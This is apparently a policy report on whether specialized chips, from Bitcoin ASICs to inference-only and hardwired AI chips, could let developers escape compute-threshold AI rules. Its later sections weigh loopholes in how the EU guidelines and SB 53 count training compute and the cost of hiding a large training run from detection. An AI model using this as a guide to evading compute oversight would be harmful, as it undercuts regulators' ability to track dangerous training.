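Bitcoin keeps its record of payments in blocks, and computers called miners compete to add the next one. To win, a miner must find a number that gives a result below a target when it is combined with a summary of the block and run twice through a scrambling function called SHA-256. The best known method is to try one number after another, and each try is called a hash. The network adjusts the target about every two weeks so that a new block appears roughly every ten minutes. Miners with faster machines therefore take a larger share of the reward from slower ones, without increasing the total.

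Hobbyists moved through four kinds of hardware in four years. Taylor (2017) and *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) give enough figures to compare the energy each kind used. The examples are typical machines of each kind, but not always the first.

| Hardware | When mining with it began | Example | Energy per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
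| CPU | January 2009 | Two Intel Core i7 processors | 2,385 joules |
| GPU | Autumn 2010 | AMD Radeon 7970 | 419 joules |
| FPGA (field-programmable gate array) | June 2011 | Board with four chips | 45 joules |
| First ASICs | January 2013 | ASICMiner USB stick | 7.6 joules |
| 16-nanometer ASICs | Mid-2015 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 0.1 joules |

The ASICMiner chip was made with a 130-nanometer process about a decade older than the GPU's, but it still used over 50 times less energy per hash. Better transistors explain part of the later gains. Comparing chips made with the same process isolates the effect of design. Xie and colleagues calculated that a 28-nanometer ASIC would use about 820 times less energy per hash than the Radeon, which is also a 28-nanometer chip.

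SHA-256 suits custom circuits very well. It consists of 32-bit additions, simple logic and rotations, which shift a number's bits in a circle by a fixed number of places. A custom chip can do a fixed rotation with just a pattern of wires, while a GPU has to carry out an instruction. DES has similar steps that rearrange bits, which is why it is slow in software and fast in hardware.

GPU mining became unprofitable within months of the first ASIC deliveries. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Taylor uses, a Radeon 7970 used about $2 of electricity a day for each billion hashes per second. By September 2013 miners together computed about a million billion hashes per second and shared 3,600 bitcoins a day, worth about $130 each. A GPU owner therefore earned about 47 cents for every $2 spent on electricity.

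It was cheap to start making Bitcoin mining chips. ASICMiner's three founders raised about $160,000 in August 2012, mostly from members of online forums, and were mining with their own chips by the following February. Their American rival Butterfly Labs had announced its ASICs first, but the chips used four to eight times as much power as expected, and the company took until late 2013 to clear its orders.

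A few firms soon dominated the manufacture of mining chips. Taylor counted more than 37 attempts to build a Bitcoin ASIC by 2017 but named only two main makers with current chips, BitFury and Bitmain. By 2025 Bitmain supplied most new machines, and two other Chinese-founded firms, MicroBT and Canaan, supplied nearly all the rest. Taylor calculated that a mining machine typically earned more than half its lifetime income in its first three months, so machines delivered late were worth much less to buyers.

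### Currencies designed to resist ASICs

Some programmers disliked this concentration and designed currencies that ordinary computers could keep mining. Each design removed a feature that had helped Bitcoin ASICs, so these currencies were in effect experiments on what makes specialization worthwhile.

Litecoin, launched in 2011, requires about 128 kilobytes of memory for each hash, which the miner must read in an unpredictable order. Designers can fit that much memory on the chip itself, so the requirement didn't prevent ASICs, and companies were selling them for Litecoin by 2014. According to figures from Xie and colleagues, a 28-nanometer ASIC uses about 155 times less energy than a GPU to mine Litecoin. The greater memory requirement reduced the ASIC's advantage to about a fifth of what it was for Bitcoin.

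Ethereum, launched in 2015, went much further. Its miners had to read random parts of a growing data set of more than a gigabyte. This was far too large for on-chip memory, so mining speed depended mostly on how quickly a machine could read external memory, which GPUs do well. Bitmain's first Ethereum ASIC, in 2018, computed 180 million hashes per second using 800 watts, about the same efficiency as a carefully tuned GPU. A 2022 model was two to three times as efficient as the GPUs of its day. Ethereum abandoned mining that September.

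Monero's developers instead changed the currency's hash function when ASICs for it appeared in 2018. The network lost more than half its mining speed almost at once because the ASICs no longer worked. After several more changes, the developers adopted a function in 2019 that makes miners run randomly generated programs. CPUs are the best machines for running unpredictable programs, and they have dominated Monero mining since.

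### How AI training compares

The largest gains came from tasks with a fixed algorithm, little memory traffic and simple operations, and from buyers who profited from speed alone. The table compares the tasks. Its last column mixes measures of speed, cost and energy, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Task | Does the algorithm change? | Data to handle | Operations | Gain from custom hardware |
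|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES search | No | Two 8-byte blocks and a key | Bit logic | About 90× the speed of a PC processor |
| Gravity (GRAPE-6) | Rarely | Positions of stars, each reused many times | One formula | About 150× the peak speed per yen |
| Molecules (Anton) | Slowly | About 46 atoms per chip | A few formulas | 50× or more in speed |
| Bitcoin | No | An 80-byte summary of the block | Logic and addition | About 820× less energy |
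| Ethereum | No, until mining ended | More than 1 gigabyte | Logic and random reads | Up to 3× less energy |
| Training a model with 100 billion weights | Often | At least 1.6 terabytes across all chips | Mostly 8- or 16-bit multiplication | About 1.2 to 3× less energy |

Designers of Bitcoin chips can leave out everything except SHA-256, because changing the function would require agreement across the whole Bitcoin network. Matrix multiplication, the core of AI training, has also changed little in a decade, but the steps around it and the number formats change often, so designers of training chips have to guess what developers will want in three years.

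The difference in memory traffic is greater still. An EFF search unit could work for about half an hour, trying four billion keys, before the PC had to give it a new starting point, and the units never needed to communicate with one another. Xie and colleagues recommend large arrays of ASICs for this kind of work, which consists of many independent jobs, and distinguish it from a single computation whose parts depend on each other. Training is the second kind, and they describe most deep learning as "ultimately memory-bound".

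Training uses fairly simple, low-precision operations, so it meets that condition in part. But custom chips gained so much at codebreaking and mining because general processors had no circuits for those tasks, whereas GPUs now have circuits for multiplying matrices. Xie and colleagues calculated that a custom neural-network chip would use about 112 times less energy per operation than Nvidia's K20X, a 2012 GPU without such circuits. They also found that training an image-recognition network cost about half as much on Google's TPU v2 as on Nvidia's V100, a GPU which does have such circuits. Part of that saving came from the training method, since the TPU run took 64 passes through the data and the GPU run took 84.

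A Bitcoin miner earns money from every hash, starting on the first day, and can use the income to buy more chips. An AI developer gets little from a half-finished training run and usually wants to train later models on the same hardware. Someone training a single model in secret might care less about later models and more about low electricity use, and so be more likely than an ordinary AI company to buy a narrow chip.

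One objection is that AI architectures may be stabilizing. If the transformer lasts another decade, a company could design a chip around it with little risk of the chip becoming outdated.

Ethereum mining provides a rough test of how much a stable algorithm would help. Its core method stayed the same for seven years, and miners earned billions of dollars a year at the peak, yet ASIC makers gained only a factor of two or three over GPUs because their chips had to read the same kind of memory. Memory limits training less, since a training chip can reuse each number it reads many times. But a chip built for a fixed transformer would still have to read weights and share adjustments to them with other chips. If those transfers took a quarter of a GPU's energy, for example, a chip that used no energy for anything else would be only four times as efficient.

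Anton is the best counterexample, because its designers specialized the communication as well as the arithmetic. They could do this because the whole problem fit in on-chip memory. Among AI chips, Cerebras's wafer-sized chips come closest to making that possible, but training a model with 100 billion weights would take the memory of at least 37 of them.

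## Which dangerous systems a specialized chip could train

Most start-ups with specialized AI chips aim them at inference, where most of the demand is. A chip that only does inference can't do a whole training run. But developers now do a lot of inference during training, and users can make a finished model more capable by using more computing on each answer. The value of such a chip to someone outside the rules therefore depends on the kind of system they want to build.

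### Pretraining a large general model

Pretraining needs a chip that can do the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates, with the memory and fast links that make training hard to specialize for. The forward pass accounts for two of the six operations per weight per token, so an inference chip that did it instantly would make the run at most 1.5 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller, because the backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, and copying those to another machine takes time.

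Some training methods have no backward pass. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University fine-tuned language models with a method called MeZO, which nudges all the weights in a random direction, checks whether the error rises or falls, and then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. Any chip that can run a model and change its weights could do this. But a random nudge provides far less information than a backward pass, so the method takes many more steps and works best for small adjustments to an already good model. Nobody has pretrained a leading language model this way, and the forward passes would count toward a training-run threshold like any other operations.

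For pretraining, then, the chips that matter are trainable ones such as Google's TPUs, with an energy advantage of perhaps 1.2 to 3 times.

### Reinforcement learning is mostly waiting for text

In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model uses inference to generate a batch of attempts, called rollouts. The training software then adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well, and the updated model generates the next batch.

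*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which rollouts took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step's time. The paper's own test found 49% for ordinary responses and 58% for longer chains of reasoning. Length affects the share a great deal, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a share above 95% when rollouts could run to 32,000 tokens.

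Generation's share of operations is much lower. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the operations for generating, scoring and learning separately. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so generation makes up a quarter of the total, excluding scoring, if the developer uses every attempt once. If the developer discards three quarters of the attempts as uninformative, generation's share rises to 57%.

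Generating text takes a larger share of a training step's time than of its operations because the GPU spends much of that time waiting for memory, as *SortedRL* (2026) points out. If generation takes 80% of the time but only a quarter of the operations, the GPU is working at a twelfth of the speed it reaches during the rest of the step. Inference chips are designed to reduce this delay, as are some GPUs with slow arithmetic and fast memory, such as Nvidia's H20.

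Suppose a chip generates text ten times as fast as a GPU. If generation takes half the time in each training step, the step becomes 1.8 times as fast. If generation takes 70% of the time, the step becomes 2.7 times as fast. At 90%, it becomes 5.3 times as fast, which is a larger speedup than any specialized chip is likely to achieve in pretraining.

DeepMind divided the work this way when it trained AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi in 2017, using 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and fewer than a hundred second-generation TPUs to update the network. The first-generation chips made up nearly all of the hardware, even though they could not train anything on their own. However, AlphaZero's network was tiny by current standards, which made it easy to send new weights to thousands of chips.

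That transfer is harder with a large language model. A model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each has 200 gigabytes to send after every update. Gholipour and colleagues describe a system that sends only the weights that change in a step, which are under 2% of the total. This would cut the transfer to about 4 gigabytes plus a record of which weights changed. They also point out that the generating chip must assign nearly the same probability to each token as the training software does. A difference in rounding can distort what the model learns, so a chip that saves energy by using very low-precision numbers may produce attempts that are fast but less useful.

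GPU owners are also recovering the lost time with software. The same survey lists Meta's LlamaRL, which made each step 10.7 times as fast for a model with 405 billion weights on 1,024 H100s, largely by overlapping generation and learning. An inference chip has to beat GPUs that run software like this.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning?

Published figures for 2025 vary widely on how much compute post-training used relative to pretraining. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU-hours to turn its base model into the reasoning model R1, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million it had used to train the base model. For V3.2, released at the end of the year, it reported that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4 in July, xAI showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

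Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, says that 85% of the compute behind its Composer 2.5 model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model. This is the clearest figure for 2026, but it doesn't apply to companies that pretrain their own models, and part of the 85% may be further pretraining on code. Leading developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and later training.

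In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue that reinforcement learning had become the main source of progress, citing OpenAI's use of the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning's share of training compute will keep growing. In its model, the best division of a compute budget always gives pretraining the most, and reinforcement learning's share first rises with the budget and then falls. The model describes a very simple network, so it is weak evidence about real ones.

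If reinforcement learning takes half of a developer's chip time and generation takes 80% of that half, a chip that generates ten times as fast would make the whole training program about 1.6 times as fast. With DeepSeek-R1's proportions, the same chip would save less than 4% of the training time.

### Four chips for running models

Chips sold for inference differ in how firmly their designers have fixed the model.

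| Chip | Where the weights are | Can the owner change the weights? | Can it do a full training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's LPU | On-chip memory, 230 megabytes per chip | Yes | Not designed for it |
| Cerebras's WSE-3 | On-chip memory, 44 gigabytes per wafer, or separate memory units | Yes | Yes |
| Etched's Sohu | High-bandwidth memory, 144 gigabytes per chip | Yes, but only for a transformer | Not designed for it |
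| Taalas's HC1 | Permanent circuits | Only in small add-ons | No |

Groq's first chip has no external memory. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill about 435 of them. Training the same model with the usual 16 bytes per weight would take about 7,000 chips, not counting those needed to store intermediate results. Such chips are much better suited to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, since their owner can load new weights after each update. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, which suggests it saw value in the approach.

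Cerebras competes with Groq at fast inference, but its chips are general enough to also train models. Etched projected in 2024 that eight of its Sohu chips could replace 160 H100s at inference. Even if that is right, Sohu would help only with the generation part of reinforcement learning, and only while the developer used transformers.

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has taken chip specialization furthest. Its HC1 chip runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose 8 billion weights are built into the circuit. Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* reports the company's claim that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user at around 200 watts. Electronics For You puts ordinary accelerators below 2,000 tokens per second.

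The HC1's energy advantage may be smaller than its speed advantage. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so generating 17,000 tokens per second takes about 270 trillion operations per second, or 1.4 trillion per joule. An H100 running at its peak speed and rated 700 watts matches that figure per joule, at higher numerical precision. It falls far short of its peak when generating a single answer but comes closer when generating hundreds in parallel, as it can in reinforcement learning. This comparison assumes that the HC1 can generate text for only one user at a time. It would be more efficient if it can serve several users at once at full speed.

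The HC1 can't take part in ordinary reinforcement learning because its weights never change. But it has some memory for low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that the chip applies on top of the fixed ones. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab found in 2025 that training only adapters can work as well in reinforcement learning as training every weight, so a developer could in principle generate attempts on an HC1 and keep updating its adapters. The chip uses a 3-bit format combined with 6-bit values, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The training software would have to closely reproduce the rounding this causes to avoid the mismatch that Gholipour and colleagues describe.

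Taalas advertises a two-month process for putting a new model on a chip. That is quick for chipmaking but much slower than a single round of attempts from a 32-billion-weight model, which takes 15 to 20 minutes according to *SortedRL*. The technology may still spread, since AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's designs with its own GPUs.

### Synthetic data and distillation

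A hardwired chip is much more useful when the model generating text doesn't need to change. For example, developers use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to math problems, and train a new model on the best of it. In one form of this, called distillation, the new model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher).

Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion weights generates a trillion tokens, and a student model with 10 billion weights is trained on all of them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 operations and training the student takes 6 × 10^22, so an inference chip could do 77% of the work. If the developer keeps only one token in ten and still wants a trillion, generation takes 2 × 10^24 operations, or 97% of the total. A cluster of 100 H100s could train the student in under three weeks.

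*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens when a developer repeatedly lets a model think for longer than usual and then trains a new model to give the improved answers directly. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned Go by such a cycle, with 25,000 games between updated versions. Go has a clear winner, so every round produced reliable feedback. Mathematics and programming offer similar feedback, but in fields where answers are hard to check, the new model may learn the old one's mistakes.

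The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning might also help train other models. Developers usually discard these attempts after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a record of what the model learned, alongside the weights. If this record is enough to train another model, one group could pay to generate the attempts and many others could train on them.

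### Do the rules count generated text?

Whether the computing used to generate text counts toward a developer's training total depends on the wording of each rule, not on the chip. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), developers should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's abilities. In their example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the computing for all 100. The guidelines don't mention attempts in reinforcement learning, but the general rule plainly covers them.

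The text of SB 53 in AGORA, a database of AI laws, mentions reinforcement learning but not synthetic data (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A regulator could argue that generating this data is part of the "original training run", but a developer could argue that it is preparation.

| Work | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Counted under the general rule | Counted |
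| Synthetic data the developer keeps private | Counted, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data anyone can download | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score attempts | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not counted | Not counted |

The largest gap in the count is the compute used to train the teacher. That training may have taken 10^26 operations, but a student that learns from the teacher's private output adds only the operations used to generate that output to its own total. In the example above, the student's European total would be 2.6 × 10^23 operations, or about 2 × 10^24 with heavy filtering. Both totals are well below 10^25 and would be the same on any chip.

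When a developer starts from someone else's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total under the EU guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor's 85% share of the total would be well over that threshold, at more than five times the original compute. The FAQ also says that the guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

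Outsiders also have difficulty estimating the compute used for generation from hardware. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes in its cost estimates that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining but 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. An inspector who knows only the number of GPUs and the hours they ran could be wrong by a factor of four, and would know even less about the utilization of an unfamiliar inference chip. The developer can count tokens instead. The EU guidelines allow either method and call for accuracy within 30%.

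### Ord's argument about inference after training

No training-run threshold counts the computing that users spend on a finished model. Ord argues that this could break the whole approach. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. From earlier research, Ord takes the estimate that ten times as much inference often helps as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. With a value in the middle, the rule of thumb is

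effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7.

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds up to 10^27. Its training compute would still be a tenth of the European threshold.

The formula also applies to better inference chips. If a chip makes inference ten times cheaper, its owner can run ten times as much for the same money, which is equivalent to about five times as much pretraining. Making inference three times cheaper is equivalent to about 2.2 times as much pretraining. The extra inference adds nothing to the training total, and the owner could start from a downloaded open model and train nothing. An inference-only chip therefore weakens training-run thresholds more directly here than in reinforcement learning, where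 inference operations count toward the total.

Ord concedes that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, after which further computing doesn't help. The plateaus have been rising, and OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But the benefits are greatest for problems whose answers a computer can check. These include finding flaws in software, because a program can test whether an attack works. A computer can't check a plan for a biological attack this way, so cheap inference should add less to that danger.

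Heavy inference also limits how widely a model can be used. If every answer takes 100 times as much computing, the same cluster can handle only 1% as many tasks. This would slow someone who wanted to run thousands of copies of a dangerous model, but not someone who needed one good answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's work on the economics of inference, argues that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. If so, cost is only a temporary protection, with or without special chips.

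The same reply contains a better defense of thresholds. It agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve with enough effort, but says that more reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve tasks it could not solve with any amount of inference. On this view, training still limits what a model can do, and inference determines how close to that limit a user gets. A threshold on training would remain a useful first filter, provided regulators tested each model with as much inference as a determined user could afford.

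Counting inference toward the threshold would be awkward, because whether a model fell under the rule would depend on how people used it. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. Since most large language models now get such training, this would in effect lower the threshold to 10^24 for nearly all of them. Cluster thresholds work better for inference, since the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted covers hardware that can run AI models as well as hardware that can train them, and a large cluster of inference chips would therefore need monitoring. But Ord points out that inference is much easier than training to spread over many sites, and small sites could each stay below the limit.

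### Models trained on biological sequences

Some dangerous systems might need very little compute. The table compares some well-known biological models with the 10^23-operation threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models of this kind. The operation counts are estimates, and the costs are based on H100s running at 40% utilization and Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

| Model | What it works with | Training operations | H100-hours | Cost of renting |
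|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein shapes | 3 × 10^21 | 2,100 | $3,000–6,000 |
| Evo (2024) | Genomes of microbes | 1.3 × 10^22 | 8,800 | $13,000–27,000 |
| *The order's threshold* | | 10^23 | 70,000 | $105,000–210,000 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 750,000 | $1.1–2.3 million |
| Evo 2 (2025) | Genomes of all kinds of life | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.6 million | $2.3–4.7 million |

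ESM3 and Evo 2 each took more operations to train than the order's threshold, but only ESM3 was released while the order was in force. Both are below the European threshold, and the AI Act would probably not cover them even if they exceeded it. The *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, and neither model generates any of these.

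Useful genome design doesn't require a frontier-sized training run. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo and the smaller version of Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

A specialized chip would barely help such a project. At the order's threshold, a chip three times as efficient as an H100 would save at most $140,000, which is less than EFF spent on a codebreaking machine with far simpler chips. It also wouldn't make the project much easier to hide. Sixty-four H100s could reach 10^23 operations in about 46 days while drawing about 64 kilowatts, which is too little for satellites to detect. Even the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could train a model like Evo in 23 days.

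Narrow models may also be a poor fit for specialized chips. Evo and Evo 2 use a design called StripedHyena, which replaces much of the transformer with other operations so that the model can read very long stretches of DNA. A chip that runs only transformers could not run either model. A designer could make a chip for StripedHyena, but the market would be tiny and biologists might soon prefer another design.

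This would change if dangerous biological models came to need 10^25 operations or more, because hardware costs would then matter as they do for general models. At present, data and laboratory skill are scarcer than hardware. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, so the model performs poorly on them. Restricting access to the most dangerous data and screening orders for synthetic DNA would work equally well whatever chips a developer used.

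## What a custom training chip costs and who could have one made

A better training chip would weaken compute thresholds only if someone outside the rules could pay for it and find companies to make it. EFF built its codebreaking machine for under $250,000, and ASICMiner's founders began with about $160,000. A chip for training large models costs far more, and it has to compete with GPUs that already train them well.

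### From design to working cluster

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding which number formats the chip handles, how much memory it has and how it exchanges data with other chips. They then describe the circuits in a hardware language and simulate them to look for errors, which is called verification. Layout software turns the description into exact positions for transistors and wires. At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to a foundry, which makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the circuit onto silicon. An error missed during verification can mean paying for new masks.

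Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Moonwalk*, priced these steps for several custom chips at late-2016 prices. Their inputs for a simple neural-network chip, made with a 16-nanometer process, give roughly this breakdown:

| Step | One-time cost |
|---|---|
| Circuit design and verification | $0.6 million |
| Layout | $1.0 million |
| Licensed circuit blocks | $1.0 million |
| Masks | $5.7 million |
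| Package design | $0.1 million |
| Server board and software | $0.2 million |
| Total | $8.6 million |

The licensed blocks are ready-made circuits for common jobs such as sending data to other chips. Layout is expensive partly because the software license for one engineer costs $20,000 a month, which is more than it costs to employ the engineer.

A modern training chip takes much more work to design. Khazraee and colleagues allowed 30 person-months for the circuit design, whereas Dally estimates 3,000 person-years for a new GPU. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the cost of a specialized chip at about $80 million with the best manufacturing process of 2018 and $30 million with an older one. AI companies rarely publish what their chips cost to design. At $300,000 per person-year, Dally's figure implies $900 million in labor alone.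 A more specialized chip might take half as much work, so $500 million is a plausible rough estimate, though the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

Making each chip costs extra. A training chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which a packaging company mounts beside the processor on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI notes that larger packages create more opportunities for failure, and that each failed package wastes more valuable parts. Engineers then test the chips, and other companies build servers around them. Celestica was to build the servers for OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*.

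The chip also needs a compiler, which translates a neural network into instructions the chip can carry out, and other software that keeps thousands of chips working together. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks Nvidia's software advantage comes from both its own programming tools and the many models and open-source programs that outside developers have built around its GPUs. Zhao Ying (2026), who reported Patel's remark for Wallstreetcn, says a chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to go from design to mass production.

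Other estimates are longer, partly because they count from a different starting point. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years for designing an ASIC from scratch, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out for a chip made with a leading process. The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip, which only does inference. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that OpenAI began in the middle of 2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months after it started hiring the team. It planned to begin deployment at the end of 2026, about two and a half years after the project began, even though it was a rich company working with an experienced chip designer, Broadcom.

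### When a custom chip pays for itself

A custom chip saves money if

GPUs replaced × saving per GPU > one-time design cost.

Suppose a custom chip costs $500 million to design, and each one does the work of a $40,000 GPU for $20,000. The developer would break even after replacing 25,000 GPUs, which is close to the 29,000 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^25 operations over the same period needs only 2,900 H100s. Replacing those would save $58 million, leaving the developer $442 million worse off than with GPUs. Even if the custom chips were free, the developer would not recover the design cost, because 2,900 GPUs cost only $116 million.

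The table varies the assumptions but keeps the GPU price at $40,000.

| Design cost | Cost of the same work, compared with a GPU | GPUs replaced to break even | Operations by that many H100s in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17% less | 75,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| $500 million | Half | 25,000 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| $500 million | A third | 18,750 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| $500 million | A tenth | 13,900 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
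| $100 million | Half | 5,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| $50 million | Half | 2,500 | 8.5 × 10^24 |

Once a custom chip halves the cost of doing a GPU's work, further improvements to the chip make little difference to the break-even point, because the saving can't exceed the GPU's price. A cheaper design process lowers the break-even point in direct proportion.

These figures make the custom chip look better than it should in one respect, because Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 is for Nvidia's B300, which is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. A run of 10^26 operations needs only about 11,600 B300s, which would cost $464 million. Halving that cost would save $232 million, less than half the cost of designing the chip. As GPUs become cheaper per operation, the smallest run that justifies a custom chip gets bigger.

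The calculation also assumes that the owner keeps the chips in use for as long as a GPU would last. Someone who wanted to train only one model could rent GPUs instead. Renting 29,000 H100s for 100 days (about 70 million GPU-hours) would cost $104 million to $209 million at the prices Epoch AI uses. Halving that cost with a custom chip would save at most about a fifth of what the chip cost to design.

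Khazraee and colleagues use a rule of thumb for whole data centers. A custom system at least breaks even if the existing hardware costs more than twice the design cost and the new hardware does the same work for less than half the money. For a $500 million design, this means replacing at least $1 billion worth of GPUs, again 25,000 of them.

In their examples, custom chips met the second condition so easily that the design cost was the only real obstacle. For the same speed, a 28-nanometer neural-network chip cost about 400 times less to own and run than a server with a 2012 GPU. They therefore recommended using an older manufacturing process, which sacrifices some efficiency but lowers the design cost. The neural-network chip would cost $3.3 million to design at 40 nanometers instead of $8.6 million at 16.

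That advice helps little when the chip has to compete with a current GPU. In the same model, going back from 16 to 28 nanometers makes the same amount of computing about 2.5 times as expensive, which would cancel most of a threefold advantage.

### A general chip that keeps improving

Thompson and Spanuth also model the choice over time. A buyer can either pay more for a specialized chip and keep it, or buy cheaper general-purpose processors and replace them as better ones come out. Specialization pays off sooner if the speedup is large, if the buyer needs many chips, or if general-purpose processors improve slowly.

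When CPUs were improving by 48% a year, a specialized chip 100 times as fast as a CPU had to sell about 83,000 units to be worthwhile, and one twice as fast had to sell about a million. After CPU progress slowed to 8% a year, those numbers fell to 15,000 and 81,000, which helps explain why specialized chips became common when they did. Both numbers for the chip that was twice as fast are well above the 25,000 in the main example, partly because a CPU costs much less than a $40,000 GPU, so replacing one saves less.

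GPUs are now the general-purpose processors of AI training, and their improvement isn't slowing down. Kumar and Manning assumed in their forecast that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient every year, which is faster than CPUs ever improved. If the cost of GPU computing falls at that rate, a custom chip designed to compute at half the cost of today's GPUs loses its advantage after about 17 months. Designers therefore aim to beat future GPUs, but they have to guess how good those will be.

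### Paying for secrecy

Someone trying to hide a training run might accept a loss. The condition then becomes

savings + value of concealment > design cost.

For the run of 10^25 operations, concealment would have to be worth at least $442 million to justify a custom chip, which seems unlikely. The 2,900 H100s would draw about 2.9 megawatts, already too little for satellites to detect reliably, so a more efficient chip would do little more to hide the run.

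A run of 10^26 operations is a more serious case, because a chip three times as efficient would cut the power draw from 29 megawatts to about 10. But a developer could get the same reduction by using 10,000 H100s for 290 days, which requires no design work and would finish long before a new chip came back from the foundry. Only a group that planned several large runs, or needed results quickly once the chips arrived, would have good reason to prefer the custom chip.

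Making a large training chip would also involve many people who could reveal the project. EFF's chip project needed fewer than ten people, but a large training chip needs hundreds of engineers, as well as a foundry, a memory maker and a packaging company. Some of these companies are legally required to check their customers. A group that bought GPUs through intermediaries would have to trust far fewer people. A state that controlled all of these companies would worry less about leaks, but it would still have to keep its engineers quiet for years.

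### If models change before the chip arrives

Sara Hooker, the critic of fixed thresholds, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software of the time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, whose basic methods researchers had worked out decades before GPUs made large networks practical.

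A chip designer has to predict what kind of model developers will be using when the chip is ready. If there is a 50% chance that developers will have moved to a kind the chip doesn't suit, the expected savings are halved, and the break-even point in the main example rises from 25,000 GPUs to 50,000.

A chip tuned closely to one company's models could lose much of its advantage on another's, even if both companies use transformers. According to Zhao's article, Patel says that OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's, and that they differ in the sizes of the matrices they multiply and in how their layers are arranged. He thinks that TPUs might be a bad choice for OpenAI's direction, and that training on GPUs might be equally bad for Anthropic and Google.

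A company that designs both the model and the chip can tailor each to the other. Anthropic said in August that it was hiring engineers to do this, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic builds custom AI chip team amid hardware shortages*. A secretive developer could do the same, but would have to choose a type of model at least two years before training it. The model would probably be behind the best ones of the time. That is a serious drawback for a company with competitors, but less so for someone who only needs a model to reach a fixed level of danger.

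### Does AI make chip design cheaper?

OpenAI says it and Broadcom took the Jalapeño chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that this may be the fastest development of any advanced high-performance ASIC. In a later post, OpenAI says AI explored possible designs and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification.

The nine months and the 16 months reported by Shan and colleagues are compatible if the shorter count leaves out hiring and early planning. It is harder to tell how much AI sped up the project. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses many of its own circuits across customers' chips, which also saves time, and a chip that only does inference is simpler than one that also trains. OpenAI did not say in its announcements how long the project would have taken without AI.

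The finished chip, OpenAI's Jalapeño, seems to be good. Shan and colleagues tested it and called it industry-leading, although they write that first-generation chips are generally not competitive. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) cautions that Nvidia will have newer products by the time OpenAI deploys Jalapeño in large numbers.

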